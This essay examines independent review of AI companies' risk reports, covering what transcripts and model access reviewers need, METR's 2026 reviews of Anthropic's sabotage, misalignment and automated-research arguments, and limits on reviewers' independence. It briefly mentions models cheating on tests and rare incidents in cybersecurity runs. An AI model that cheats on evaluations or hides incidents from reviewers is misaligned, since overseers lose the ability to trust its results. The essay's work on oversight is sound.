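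The reviewer also needs complete transcripts of the tests, including the model's reasoning where it is available. The reviewer cannot tell from a score alone whether the model refused, cheated, ran out of time or failed because the task was broken. Excerpts can mislead even when the developer picks them at random, because they can miss rare incidents. If each of the three incidents that Anthropic found in its 141,006 cybersecurity test runs came from a single run, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of containing any of them.

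Outsiders have had trouble getting these records. In a letter dated 10 August 2026, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of the incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, Casar's office said the company had not fully answered questions on several matters, including the prompts and the models' reasoning. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

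A reviewer checking an inability argument needs access to the pre-mitigation model, or a helpful-only version of it, so that refusals don't distort the scores. A reviewer checking a safeguards argument also needs it, to see how much help the safeguards block.

These three things are enough for a case based on tests, but companies increasingly rely on other evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When that happens, the company has to rely on evidence such as staff surveys and the pace of its own research. To check such evidence, a reviewer needs access to the company as well as the model.

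### Who had access in late 2026

METR has done much of the published outside work on Anthropic's arguments, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it received redacted and unredacted drafts. In September 2026, before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. The next month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November.

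Their access varied a great deal, as did that of the outside groups that tested OpenAI's models:

| Reviewer | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report only |
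| METR, November | AI research section of the same report | The private version and extensive other non-public data |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only and safeguarded versions |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 | The monitoring model's reasoning, its policies and the classifiers' verdicts |

A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but cannot discover evidence that the company left out. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and expect future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

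With better access, METR has disagreed with Anthropic on important points. It assessed the February report using a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and found in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey on how much the models helped, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

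In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its own leaders or the Trust decide whether the omitted information is needed to judge the risk. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model had not crossed the threshold, it could therefore miss the review that would have corrected the mistake. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

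Reviewers also need to be able to publish what they find. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.1 and could have vetoed the October review, although it redacted nothing from that review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the research behind the November review. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

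Anthropic's reason is understandable, but readers cannot examine the basis for the verdict. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer might have read it differently. Giving the same evidence to two independent organisations would be a better check, and would not require Anthropic to show its competitors anything.

Reviewers must also be free to give an unwelcome answer. Under its policy, Anthropic may not choose an organisation with a financial interest in the company, or one whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers. The Trust has to approve the choice, and in a full external review the company can withhold information only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights. These conditions are strong for a voluntary policy, but Anthropic still proposes its own reviewers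 and can change the rules. An offshore operator in Britain, by contrast, has to satisfy a regulator it did not choose. California's SB 53 does not fill this gap, because it leaves companies to design their own safety practices.
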